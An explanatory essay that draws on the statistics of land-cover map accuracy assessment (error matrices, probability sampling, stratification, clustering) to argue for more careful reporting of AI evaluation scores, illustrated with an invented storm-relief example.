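# What remote sensing accuracy assessment can teach AI evaluation reporting

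## How the accuracy of land-cover maps is assessed

Remote sensing is the study of the Earth's surface from a distance, mostly through satellite images. One of its main products is the land-cover map, which labels every spot in a region as forest, cropland, water, bare ground or another type of cover. Accuracy assessment is the study of how often those labels are right. Researchers have worked on it since the 1970s, and much of what they have learned is about which figures to publish and what readers can safely conclude from them. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish accuracy figures, and their readers also have to decide whether to rely on something they cannot check themselves.

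*Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) defines land cover as the observed physical cover of the land surface, including vegetation, artificial features, bare rock and soil, and inland water. Land cover is distinct from land use, which is what people do there. Map makers start with an image whose pixels each cover a square of ground, 10 to 30 metres across in many recent products. A program called a classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then assigns a land-cover class to every pixel in the region.

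*Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, by Stehman and Foody, calls labelling land cover with standard software "trivially easy". Getting the labels right is much harder, and *Global Land Cover Validation* (Strahler, Boschetti and colleagues, 2006) gives the reasons. Clouds and haze distort the signal. A pixel can straddle a forest and a field. A single class can include vegetation of very different density and structure, and the labelled examples contain mistakes. Two competent teams can therefore produce quite different maps of the same place, and existing global maps disagree about much of the land surface. Stehman and Foody write that unless somebody measures a map's accuracy, it is only "a pretty picture" of one possible state of the ground.

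Errors in land-cover maps can cause errors in the work that relies on them. Climate modellers assign each land-cover class physical properties, such as how much sunlight it reflects, and use the result in their models. Governments estimate the carbon that deforestation releases by multiplying the area of lost forest by an emission factor, so an error in the area causes a proportional error in the emissions estimate.

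### Checking a sample

Nobody can check every pixel of a global land-cover map against the ground. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, which is roughly 1.5 trillion pixels at 10 metres per pixel. A complete set of correct labels would also make the map unnecessary.

Assessors therefore pick a sample of places, use better information than the map maker had to find out what is there, and compare this with the map. The sample can be a tiny fraction of the region, because precision depends on the number of places sampled. Stehman (2020), in *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, calls it a common misunderstanding that precision depends on the share of the region sampled. If an assessor draws 1,000 pixels at random and finds 80% of them correct, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, and it is practically the same for a region of a million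 pixels as for one of a trillion. At global scale, Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, describe a reference dataset of just over 21,000 sampled clusters of pixels, which map makers have used to validate several products, including the European Space Agency's WorldCover map. A small sample also gives experts time to examine each place closely.

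*Design and Analysis for Thematic Map Accuracy Assessment* (Stehman and Czaplewski, 1998) divided accuracy assessment into three parts, and the field still uses this division.

The *sampling design* is the procedure for choosing the places. The standard recommendation is a probability sample, in which places are selected at random, every place in the region has a chance of being selected, and the assessor knows how likely each selected place was to be included. Choosing places near roads because they are easy to visit violates these conditions, as does skipping the difficult boundaries between classes. Skipping boundaries also usually makes the map look more accurate than it is.

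The *response design* is the set of rules for giving each chosen place a reference label, which records what is really there, and for deciding what counts as agreement with the map. Sometimes a person visits the site, but more often trained interpreters study detailed images, and they should not know which label the map has there. Stehman defines the reference class as the "best practical determination" of the ground condition. Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the term "ground truth" on the grounds that reference data always contain errors, even when surveyors collect them on foot. Strictly speaking, map accuracy is therefore the extent to which a map agrees with a better source.

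The *analysis* turns the comparisons into accuracy estimates. It has to match the sampling design, so if some kinds of place were more likely to be selected than others, the formulas must weight them to correct for that.

### A small error matrix

The analysis centers on the error matrix, or confusion matrix, which tabulates the map's labels against the reference labels. Stehman's example has three classes: artificial surface, natural surface and water. Merging the first two into "land" gives a two-by-two matrix, the smallest possible. Each entry is a percentage of the region's area.

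| | Reference label: water | Reference label: land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map label: water** | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| **Map label: land** | 11 | 61 | 72 |
| **Total** | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Map and reference agree on the diagonal, in the cells with 21 and 61. Their sum, 82%, is the *overall accuracy*.

The other two standard measures describe one class at a time. *User's accuracy* for water is the chance that someone who visits a spot labeled "water" will find water there. The map labels 28% of the area as water and is right on 21%, so user's accuracy is 21/28, or 75%. *Producer's accuracy* is the share of the real water that the map labels as water, which may interest the map's maker more. Water covers 32% of the area, so producer's accuracy is 21/32, or 66%. Machine-learning researchers call the first measure precision and the second recall. Each measure has a matching type of error. The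 7% of the area that is land but labeled "water" is an error of commission for water, and the 11% that is water but labeled "land" is an error of omission. Every mislabeled pixel is an error of commission for the class it is assigned to and an error of omission for its true class.

In Stehman's original three-class version, the overall accuracy is 77%. Merging two of the classes raised it to 82%, with the same image and no better predictions, because confusions between artificial and natural surfaces no longer counted as errors. Overall accuracy therefore depends partly on which classes the scorer chooses to distinguish.

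Overall accuracy can also be high when a map is useless. Tyukavina and colleagues imagine a map with two classes, "change" and "no change", of a region where 5% of the land has changed. A map that labels the whole region "no change" is 95% accurate but shows none of the change its readers wanted to find.

### How the practice developed

Stehman and Foody (2019), reviewing the first fifty years of the field's main journal, *Remote Sensing of Environment*, found error matrices in a 1970 study of crop types by Haralick and colleagues. Other early checks were less rigorous. In 1975 Bryan asked people with no experience of airborne radar images to identify 32 objects in Melbourne, Florida, and reported the proportion they got right. In 1980 Jensen and colleagues checked a map of a South Carolina wetland along two lines that they had not placed at random. Congalton and Mead (1980), in *State of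 the art of Landsat classification accuracy assessment*, complained that assessment was "usually done as an afterthought" and that the field had neither standard methods nor standard terms. Researchers at the time did, however, often cite 85% as the accuracy of an acceptable map.

*A Review of Assessing the Accuracy of Classifications of Remotely Sensed Data* (Congalton, 1991) based all its analysis on the error matrix and did much to make the subject known. By 1998, when Stehman and Czaplewski set out their three parts, there were many articles on accuracy, but in their view none had fully described the basic structure of a statistically sound assessment.

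In 2006, Strahler and colleagues wrote guidance on global maps for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work. They noted that many scientists used global maps in their models "without concern for their quality or accuracy", often because older sources were so crude that any new map seemed an improvement. They also warned that overall accuracy "does not tell the whole story". Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, extended the advice to maps of change, which are harder to assess because change is usually rare. They expected most projects to fall short of the ideal somewhere, and asked authors to document and justify each shortfall.

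Stehman and Foody then condensed the advice into six criteria. An assessment should be map relevant, statistically rigorous, quality assured, reliable, transparent and reproducible. "Map relevant" means that the proportions in the error matrix should resemble those in the region. If 3 to 5% of a region has changed but the matrix is split equally between change and no change, the accuracy figures do not represent that region.

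In the current protocol, which CEOS endorsed in November 2025, Tyukavina and colleagues call a map without an accuracy assessment "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis" that nobody should use as a source of information. They are concerned partly because AI has made maps so quick and cheap to produce that checking has fallen behind. Sialelli and colleagues observe that map makers who come from machine learning tend to hold back some of their labelled examples, score the classifier on those, and present the score as the quality of the map. But the held-back examples are typically not a probability sample of the mapped area and may lack its difficult parts, so a high score on them cannot replace an assessment of the map.

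Accuracy assessment in practice often falls short of the field's own advice. Of the 286 articles on land cover that *Remote Sensing of Environment* published from 2014 to 2018, only about half mentioned accuracy in the title, keywords or abstract. Tyukavina and colleagues still find many assessments whose methods are poorly described and whose reference data outsiders cannot see.

### AI evaluations, and an invented storm

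An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The AI company Anthropic published a set of definitions in January 2026. A task, or test case, is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators often run several because a system's answers can vary between runs. A grader, which may be software, a person or another language model, scores some aspect of the system's performance. It often does this by comparing the system's output with a *reference answer*, the answer that the evaluator treats as true.

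A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that evaluators can give to many systems to compare them. The score is usually the percentage of cases passed. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has analysed the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for public comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", which was also true of map assessment when Congalton and Mead were writing in 1980.

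The two kinds of assessment line up as follows.

| Land-cover map | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Mapped label | System output |
| Pixel | Test case |
| Reference label | Reference answer |
| Map user | Decision maker |

We can work through the methods with an invented example. A storm has damaged many homes, and a relief agency has an AI system read 1,000 damage claims. For each claim, the system fills in nine factual fields, such as the address and the date of the damage, from the documents. It also judges whether the home is habitable, and the agency gives emergency aid based on that judgment.

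Suppose for now that all the right answers are known. The system has given 10,000 answers, ten for each claim. It got 8,820 of the 9,000 factual fields right (98%) and 600 of the 1,000 judgments (60%). That makes 9,420 correct answers out of 10,000, so the evaluation report gives an accuracy of 94.2%. This is the *headline score*, the single figure by which people will know the evaluation.

The arithmetic is correct, but 400 households have the wrong answer to the only question that decides whether they get help. The headline score barely reflects this because nine in ten answers are factual fields. If the agency replaced the system's judgments with coin tosses, it could expect about 500 correct judgments instead of 600, and the headline score would fall from 94.2% to 93.2%.

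## Separate what was measured from what is inferred

The relief agency's 94.2% mixes two kinds of answer. Anyone with the claim file can check in seconds whether the system copied the date of the damage correctly, so the date is a *checkable quantity*. Habitability is an *inferential judgment*, because the documents give some evidence about it but checking it takes expertise, more knowledge of the household, or a visit to the home. Map makers face much the same difference between land cover and land use.

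A satellite image can show that trees cover a hillside, but not how people use it. Pasture, for example, can be mapped as natural grassland. Tyukavina and colleagues also give the example of a clear-cut, an area where loggers have felled all the trees, inside a forest managed for timber. If "forest" means the presence of trees, the clear-cut is forest loss. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization defines forest as a land use, so under its definition the clear-cut is unchanged forest because the land is still used for forestry.

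Two maps that follow these two definitions can both be right about every pixel. But someone who reads a map of tree-cover loss as a map of forest turned into farmland has added a conclusion that even sharper images would not support. Assessors can check a map of tree cover with imagery alone, but to check a map of land use they also need information about what people intend to do with the land.

### Writing the decision claim first

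A *decision claim* is the statement someone acts on, such as "this system can decide on emergency aid without review". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts a procedure from educational testing for getting from a score to a decision claim. Researchers first state exactly what they want to infer. They list the conditions under which the inference would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. On this view, a test is valid only relative to a particular conclusion, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another, and broader conclusions need more evidence.

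The evaluator should write the decision claim before testing, because it is easy to find a claim that fits the results afterward. Tyukavina and colleagues likewise tell map makers to plan the accuracy assessment before they start on the map.

It helps to be pedantic about the wording. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes describing each result by five things: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The agency's decision claim might then read as follows:

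> For claims that arrive in the next six months, the current version of the system will use the documents claimants upload to reach the same habitability judgment a trained inspector would in at least 95% of cases. The agency can therefore decide on emergency aid without a caseworker reading each file.

The headline score, described in the same way, is the share of ten assorted answers per claim that matched the reference answers in 1,000 past claims. Its outcome, population and period all differ from those in the decision claim. Such mismatches are easy to miss when both descriptions use the same broad phrase, such as "claims processing". Reynolds's example is "legal tasks", which can cover both exam-style questions and a law firm's daily work.

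### Five claims between the score and the decision

In most AI evaluations, the reasoning from score to decision depends on five claims. In the storm example, we have so far assumed that the right answers are known. Now suppose that clerks produced the reference answers by reading the files.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the storm example |
|---|---|---|
| The output passed the check | A separate score for each kind of output | The system's habitability judgments match the clerks' |
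| The check agrees with careful experts | Experts judge some of the same cases without seeing the system's answers | Inspectors visit a sample of the homes and reach the same verdicts as the clerks |
| The tested cases represent those the decision concerns | A probability sample of those cases, or a study of how the tested cases differ from them | The 1,000 past claims resemble the coming ones, including those with missing photographs |
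| Behaviour in the test carries over to use | A trial of the same version under working conditions | The system does as well on live claims, from people who may know that software reads them |
| The result meets the decision's threshold | A limit on errors that the agency chose beforehand, and the margin of error of the result | At least 95% of the judgments are right |

The system in the example gets 60% of its habitability judgments right, so the agency can reject it without looking further. The other claims matter when a result looks good. Suppose a better system matches the clerks on 960 of the 1,000 judgments, or 96%. The margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below the threshold.

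Suppose inspectors then visit the homes and find that the clerks were correct for only 90% of them. If the system disagreed with the clerks only on homes they had judged correctly, it is correct for 86% of homes, and if it disagreed only on homes they had got wrong, it is correct for 94%. Either way it misses the threshold, even though it agreed with the clerks on 96% of homes.

Michael Kane, a scholar of educational testing whom Reynolds quotes, wrote that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds adds that the links may not form a chain at all. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. The reviewed drafts could still be unreliable. If the product overlooks a decisive case on 20% of requests, neither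 study would detect it, because the first involves no searching and the second covers only invented citations.

Results can fail to combine even when two studies cover the same systems and the same cases. Say the agency keeps the system that is wrong on 40% of homes but has caseworkers review its judgments, and a study of several systems finds that caseworkers catch 90% of wrong judgments on average. Multiplying 40% by the 10% they miss suggests that only 4% of the final judgments will be wrong. The calculation needs the catch rate for this particular system, however. Perhaps the other systems make blatant mistakes, while this one makes plausible mistakes of which caseworkers catch only half. Then 20% of the final judgments will be wrong. Reynolds writes the general rule as

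P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over every possible draft outcome d,

where B is a system's benchmark result, D is the outcome at the draft stage and Z is the outcome after review. An average catch rate gives only P(Z | D). Evaluators can substitute it only if, once they know the draft outcome, the benchmark result carries no further information about how well review works.

### Construct validity

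Many evaluation reports use a score as evidence of an ability, and then use that ability to justify a decision. The argument might be that a system is good at reasoning because it did well on a set of reasoning questions, and can therefore handle work that requires reasoning. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability or property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

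Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well language-model benchmarks do on this. They used a keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check to narrow 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark's subject, tasks, scoring and conclusions.

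About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking test cases from whatever datasets are readily available. Another 27.0% relied on it partly, though elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

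These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the shortfalls are too large for coding errors to explain.

One of the review's examples shows how convenience sampling can make an inference unreliable. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models have handled poorly. Someone who takes a high score to mean that the model is good at mathematics would miss this limitation.

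Bean and colleagues looked at how researchers build benchmarks, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should put the models in roughly the same order. But safety benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for detecting unsafe content and for bias often showed correlations near or below zero with others in their own group. The scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by a language model) was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept they were meant to measure.

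In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than they resembled rankings on other bias benchmarks. A better BBQ score may therefore mean only that a new model reasons better, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

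Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations between bias benchmarks do not prove that the benchmarks are flawed. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties, so two sound benchmarks could disagree. Even then, readers of a report that says only "low bias" would not know which property the evaluator tested.

The problem is harder with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. As Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, an agent's score is evidence of a capability only if the agent could not have succeeded without it. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, collects evidence that many agent evaluations are weak at several points at once:

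- An audit of ten popular agent benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven. On one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing at all passed 38%.
- Many benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. Changing which model played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real people, the simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite.
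- Of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 gave no figure for how far their graders agreed beyond what chance would produce.

Caban suggests that such losses multiply. If an evaluation keeps 70% of its validity in the choice of tasks, 80% in the simulation and 75% in the grading, at most 42% is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The calculation is useful as a warning, but it is hard to say what 70% of validity would be. Caban himself calls the model a heuristic, and he could not put a number on the grading stage for any benchmark he examined. A report is more useful if it gives the evidence for each claim separately instead of multiplying percentages into one figure.

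### Level, rank and absence

How much evidence a decision claim needs also depends on its form. It can be a claim about level ("right 90% of the time"), rank ("better than system B") or absence ("cannot do X").

A test score is a fragile estimate of how well a system will perform in real use, because anything that makes the test easier or harder than real use changes the score. Rankings are often more reliable, since a flaw that affects all systems alike doesn't change their order. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard measure of progress in computer vision. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by following the original procedure, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are decent evidence that one model classifies images better than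 another, but poor evidence of how often either will be right on other images.

When two systems have similar scores, chance can decide which ranks higher, so the evaluator needs to test both on the same cases and report the uncertainty of the difference. Many decisions also depend on whether a system performs well enough to use, which a ranking doesn't show. The agency's original system could outrank every rival and still be unfit to decide who gets aid.

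Claims that a system can't do something are the hardest to support, because it can fail for many reasons other than inability. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 is an example from outside AI safety. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using data from a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for household material hardship.

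Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data researchers usually have are very likely to be poor, not that nobody can predict such things. The survey recorded nearly 13,000 variables for those families, which is a lot for so few cases, and it missed some that mattered. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they learned that one girl's unexpectedly good grades had to do with strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not covered.

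Reports on dangerous capabilities often rely on claims that a capability is absent, and these claims need the same caution. The test itself may prevent the system from succeeding. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity test with a tight limit on how much text the agent may process. An agent that reaches the limit fails the test, but it might have succeeded with a higher limit. A system may also be able to succeed, but only rarely. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the best results came from answers that the models seldom produced.

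When a system fails all 100 attempts at a task, the evaluator has measured that it did not succeed in 100 attempts under the test conditions. The claim that it cannot succeed is an inference from that result. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts. An evaluator who sees 100 failures can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. Someone who gives the 1% system 500 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing at least one success.

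### Whether readers can be left to know the limits

A narrow score may do no harm as long as readers know its limits. For example, models now correctly read about 99.87% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old image benchmark, and researchers treat this as a sign that the benchmark is too easy. Narrow claims are also easier to support than broad ones. Reynolds points out that a law firm can test a product on its own requests, with its own lawyers reviewing the drafts, without having to settle whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general.

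Readers may not know the limits of what was measured. Vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the products drew their answers from trusted legal databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two of the leading tools, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had reasoned from how the products worked and had published no test results. Although this means buyers weren't misreading a score, the case shows how easily a true statement about a product turns into a much larger claim when nobody has written down the steps in between.

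People who had no part in the testing also rely on benchmark scores. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, list journalists, regulators and companies choosing a model among them. Even a sceptical reader cannot tell from an average score which cases the evaluator left out or who wrote the reference answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every test case. That would let outside specialists check the scores, but a busy official will not read 10,000 rows of data.

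So the report has to state the limits itself, next to the score. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, keep apart what a source directly measures, what its authors infer from it and what the survey uses it to support. An evaluation report can do the same in a few sentences. For the agency's original system, they might read:

> In 1,000 past claims, the system matched our clerks' answers on 98% of factual fields and 60% of habitability judgments. No inspector has checked the clerks' answers, and we have not tried the system on live claims. The agency should not use it to decide who receives aid.

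## Choose the cases to test

Checking answers takes time, especially when an inspector has to visit a home. Suppose the relief agency can check only 400 of the system's 10,000 answers. Depending on how it picks them and combines the results, it could report an accuracy of 79% or 94% for the same system.

### Population, frame and inclusion probability

The *target population* is the full set of cases that a conclusion is about. For a map, this is usually every pixel in the region. For the agency, it is the claims that will arrive over the next six months. The agency can't sample future claims, so it has to sample past ones and argue separately that the new ones will be similar.

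The *sampling frame* is the list, map or other specification from which the assessor draws the sample. The agency's database of 1,000 past claims is a list frame. Tyukavina and colleagues also describe area frames, in which the assessor draws random points inside a boundary without listing anything. A case missing from the frame cannot enter the sample. If the agency's database leaves out claims filed on paper, even a large sample from it cannot show how well the system reads handwriting.

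A case's *inclusion probability* is its chance of being in the sample. In a probability sample, the assessor knows these chances, but they don't have to be equal. Stehman and Foody call it a myth that a sample must contain the same mix of cases as the population. An assessor can pick extra rare cases and correct for this by giving each of them less weight.

The simplest design is *simple random sampling*, in which every possible set of 400 answers is equally likely. *Systematic sampling* takes cases at a regular interval from a random starting point. On a map, this spreads the sample evenly over the region, which tends to make the estimates more precise. The estimates become unreliable if the errors recur at the same interval as the sample. Tyukavina and colleagues expect this to be very rare on maps, but it could easily happen with the agency's database. If the database stores the ten answers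 for each claim in a fixed order, taking every 25th answer will sample only two of the ten fields. Depending on the starting point, the sample will contain either 200 habitability judgments or none.

### Strata and weights

One answer in ten is a habitability judgment, so a simple random sample of 400 answers would contain about 40 of them. The margin of error for a 95% interval is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

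where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number checked. With 60% correct out of 40, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way. The agency would learn that the system is right on somewhere between 45% and 75% of homes.

*Stratified sampling* avoids this. The assessor divides the population into strata, with each case in exactly one, and samples each stratum separately. Suppose the agency draws 200 of the 9,000 factual fields and 200 of the 1,000 judgments, and finds that 196 of the sampled fields (98%) and 120 of the sampled judgments (60%) are right. The margin for the judgments is now about 7 points.

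Adding up the two samples gives 316 correct answers out of 400, or 79%. This figure describes no real workload, because judgments make up half the sample but only a tenth of the system's answers. The correct formula weights each stratum by its share of the population:

overall accuracy = Σ Wₕpₕ = 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%,

where Wₕ is the share of stratum h and pₕ is the accuracy found there. Inclusion probabilities lead to the same result. Each field had a 1 in 45 chance of selection, so each one checked stands for 45 fields, and each judgment checked stands for five. That makes 196 × 45 + 120 × 5 = 9,420 correct answers out of 10,000.

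The best way to divide the 400 checks depends on which figure matters most. Neyman allocation, a standard formula, minimises the margin of error on overall accuracy by making each stratum's sample proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). For the storm data, it assigns 288 checks to fields and 112 to judgments.

| Design | Fields checked | Judgments checked | Margin, overall accuracy | Margin, judgments |
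|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 360 | about 40 | ±2.3 points | ±15 points |
| Equal strata | 200 | 200 | ±1.9 points | ±7 points |
| Neyman allocation | 288 | 112 | ±1.7 points | ±9 points |

Compared with the equal split, the allocation that is best for estimating the headline score improves that estimate by a fifth of a point but makes the estimate for the judgments noticeably worse. Since aid depends on the judgments, the agency should prefer the equal split, or check even more judgments and fewer fields.

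To plan a sample for a single stratum, an assessor can turn the margin formula around:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where d is the margin wanted. For judgments that are about 60% accurate, a margin of 5 points takes 369 checks. The accuracy is unknown at this stage, so the assessor has to guess it or run a small pilot. A guess of 50% is the safest because it gives the largest sample, about 384. Tyukavina and colleagues endorse an old rule of thumb of at least 50 cases per stratum, though at 60% accuracy that still leaves a margin of 14 points.

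These formulas can also produce a poor allocation. Tyukavina and colleagues give the example of a pilot study of forest loss in Nepal, in which interpreters checked 100 places in the interior of stable forests and found no loss. The formula then assigned that stratum, 18% of the country, a sample of zero. If nobody had sampled it in the pilot, it would have had no chance of selection. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend entering a small positive rate in the formula instead of zero. The agency should likewise keep checking addresses, even if the system got every address in a pilot right.

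The agency also has to stick to the sample it drew. If an inspector finds a home locked and visits the neighbours instead, the inclusion probabilities are no longer known, and the locked homes may be the abandoned ones. Stehman and Foody suggest publishing the selected locations before anyone collects reference data, so outsiders can later check whether any were moved or dropped. They also cite a review of 209 articles on one kind of map assessment. Only a third of those articles described how the researchers selected the sample.

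### Using the system's own output to form strata

Map makers often use the map they are testing to form the strata. This is valid even though the map contains errors, because the errors only affect which stratum a pixel falls into. The assessor still chooses pixels at random within each stratum, gets the reference labels from a better source, and knows exactly how large each stratum is.

The agency could also use the system's stated confidence to define strata. Suppose the system reports low confidence in 250 of its 1,000 judgments and is right on 30% of these and 70% of the other 750. A sample of 100 from each group will contain about 30 and 70 correct judgments. The unweighted average is 50%, but weighting each group by its size gives the true 60% (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 70%). If stated confidence were unrelated to accuracy, both groups would be about 60% accurate and the weighted average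 would still be 60%. Poorly chosen strata make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. When the agency later tests a new version on the same sample, it has to keep the original strata and weights, because those determined each case's chance of selection.

Strata based on the system's answers have a weakness, which Lamarche, Santoro and colleagues (2017) encountered in *Compilation and Validation of SAR and Optical Data Products* when they made a global map of lakes and rivers. Water covers only about 3% of the land. If half the sample goes to pixels that the map labels "water", the assessor will find plenty of land wrongly labelled as water. But the assessor will tend to find less of the water that the map missed, because it occurs only among pixels labelled "land", which now get half the sample instead of nearly all of it.

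Lamarche and colleagues therefore used three other water maps to form their strata: places where all three showed land, where all three showed water, and where they disagreed. They drew half the sample from places where the maps disagreed. By their figures, 2,400 pixels chosen this way would include about 84 where the new map missed water. A simple random sample of the same size would include about five, and one stratified by the new map's own labels would include about two. With so few cases, the estimated share of water that the map finds would be right on average but would vary widely from sample to sample.

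### What the hard stratum revealed

Lamarche and colleagues used this sample to compare their own map with three of the maps they had combined to make it. Interpreters labelled each place from high-resolution imagery. Lamarche and colleagues dropped places where a map had no data or the imagery was unclear, which left 2,110. Of these, 1,030 were in the stratum of disagreement, which they call error-prone.

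| Map | Overall accuracy, all strata | Overall accuracy, error-prone stratum | Share of real water found, all strata | Share of real water found, error-prone stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR-WBI (radar) | 98% | 74% | 62% | 23% |
| GIW (optical) | 98% | 86% | 78% | 67% |
| GFC-datamask (optical) | 99% | 89% | 79% | 61% |
| CCI (the combined map) | 99% | 89% | 92% | 75% |

Every map scored at least 98% overall, but in the error-prone stratum, which includes many shorelines and river banks, accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, and the radar map found less than a quarter of the water. This stratum makes up roughly 2% of the land, so a 15-point gap there changes the overall score by only 0.3 points, and someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that the choice of map hardly matters.

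The standard formula requires each stratum's weight to be its share of the land. The weights printed in the paper are not simply those shares, so the figures for all strata combined are approximate. The figures for the error-prone stratum alone don't have this problem. They leave out all the easy places, so they aren't a fair summary of any map, but they are useful to someone who is choosing between the maps and cares about shorelines.

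An AI evaluator can borrow the method by running several other systems on the same cases and sampling more heavily where their answers differ. Cases where all the systems agree still need some checks, since the systems may all make the same mistake.

### Clusters

Checking cases in groups is sometimes cheaper. In *cluster sampling*, the assessor selects groups at random, such as blocks of pixels, and then checks every case in each group (one-stage) or a random sample of them (two-stage). Stehman and Foody advise assessors to "stratify for objectives, cluster for costs". An inspector who has driven to a damaged neighbourhood can visit ten homes there for little more than the cost of visiting one.

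The saving comes at a price, because cases in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. If each cluster contributes m cases, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, then n clustered cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Say the agency picks 20 neighbourhoods and visits ten homes in each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 200 visits are worth about 105 independent ones, and the margin for the judgments grows from 7 points to about 9.

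The factual fields are clustered too. If one claim has a blurry scan, the system may misread the address, the date and the policy number together. Suppose the agency picks 40 claims and checks all nine fields in each. If errors within a claim have a correlation of 0.3, those 360 fields give about as much information as 106 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 98% figure is 2.7 points, not the 1.4 that the simple formula gives. Drawing 200 individual fields from across all 1,000 claims largely avoids the problem, because few claims will contribute more than one. AI benchmarks have clusters as well, for example when several questions refer to the same passage.

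### Test sets that nobody drew at random

Many test sets come from whatever labelled cases are available. *The illusion of success* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested one map against many test sets that differed only in their ratio of positive to negative cases. A larger share of positive cases made the map's user's accuracy and overall accuracy look higher, but producer's accuracy hardly changed.

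A hypothetical map of tea plantations finds 90% of the tea and wrongly labels 5% of other land as tea. In a test set of 100 tea pixels and 100 others, the map labels 95 pixels as tea, 90 of them correctly, so its user's accuracy is 95%. In a region where tea covers 5% of the land, 50 of every 1,000 pixels are tea. The map finds 45 of these and mislabels about 48 others as tea, so its user's accuracy is about 49%.

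Xiao and colleagues adjusted the published accuracies of 42 earlier maps for this effect and found that nearly 60% of the maps had overstated user's accuracy by 10%. For four maps, user's accuracy was off by more than 25%. They conclude that a test set should have the same proportions as the target area. This isn't necessary if the assessor knows the true proportions, because the results can be weighted instead.

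Weighting by class doesn't help if the tested cases are easier than others of the same class. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter in five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations record the crop on every declared parcel, so the true performance of a crop classifier was known. The study simulated six ways in which field teams collect labels, such as staying near roads or skipping small parcels, and compared the macro-F1 score on the collected labels with the score for the whole region. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1 and counts each class equally.

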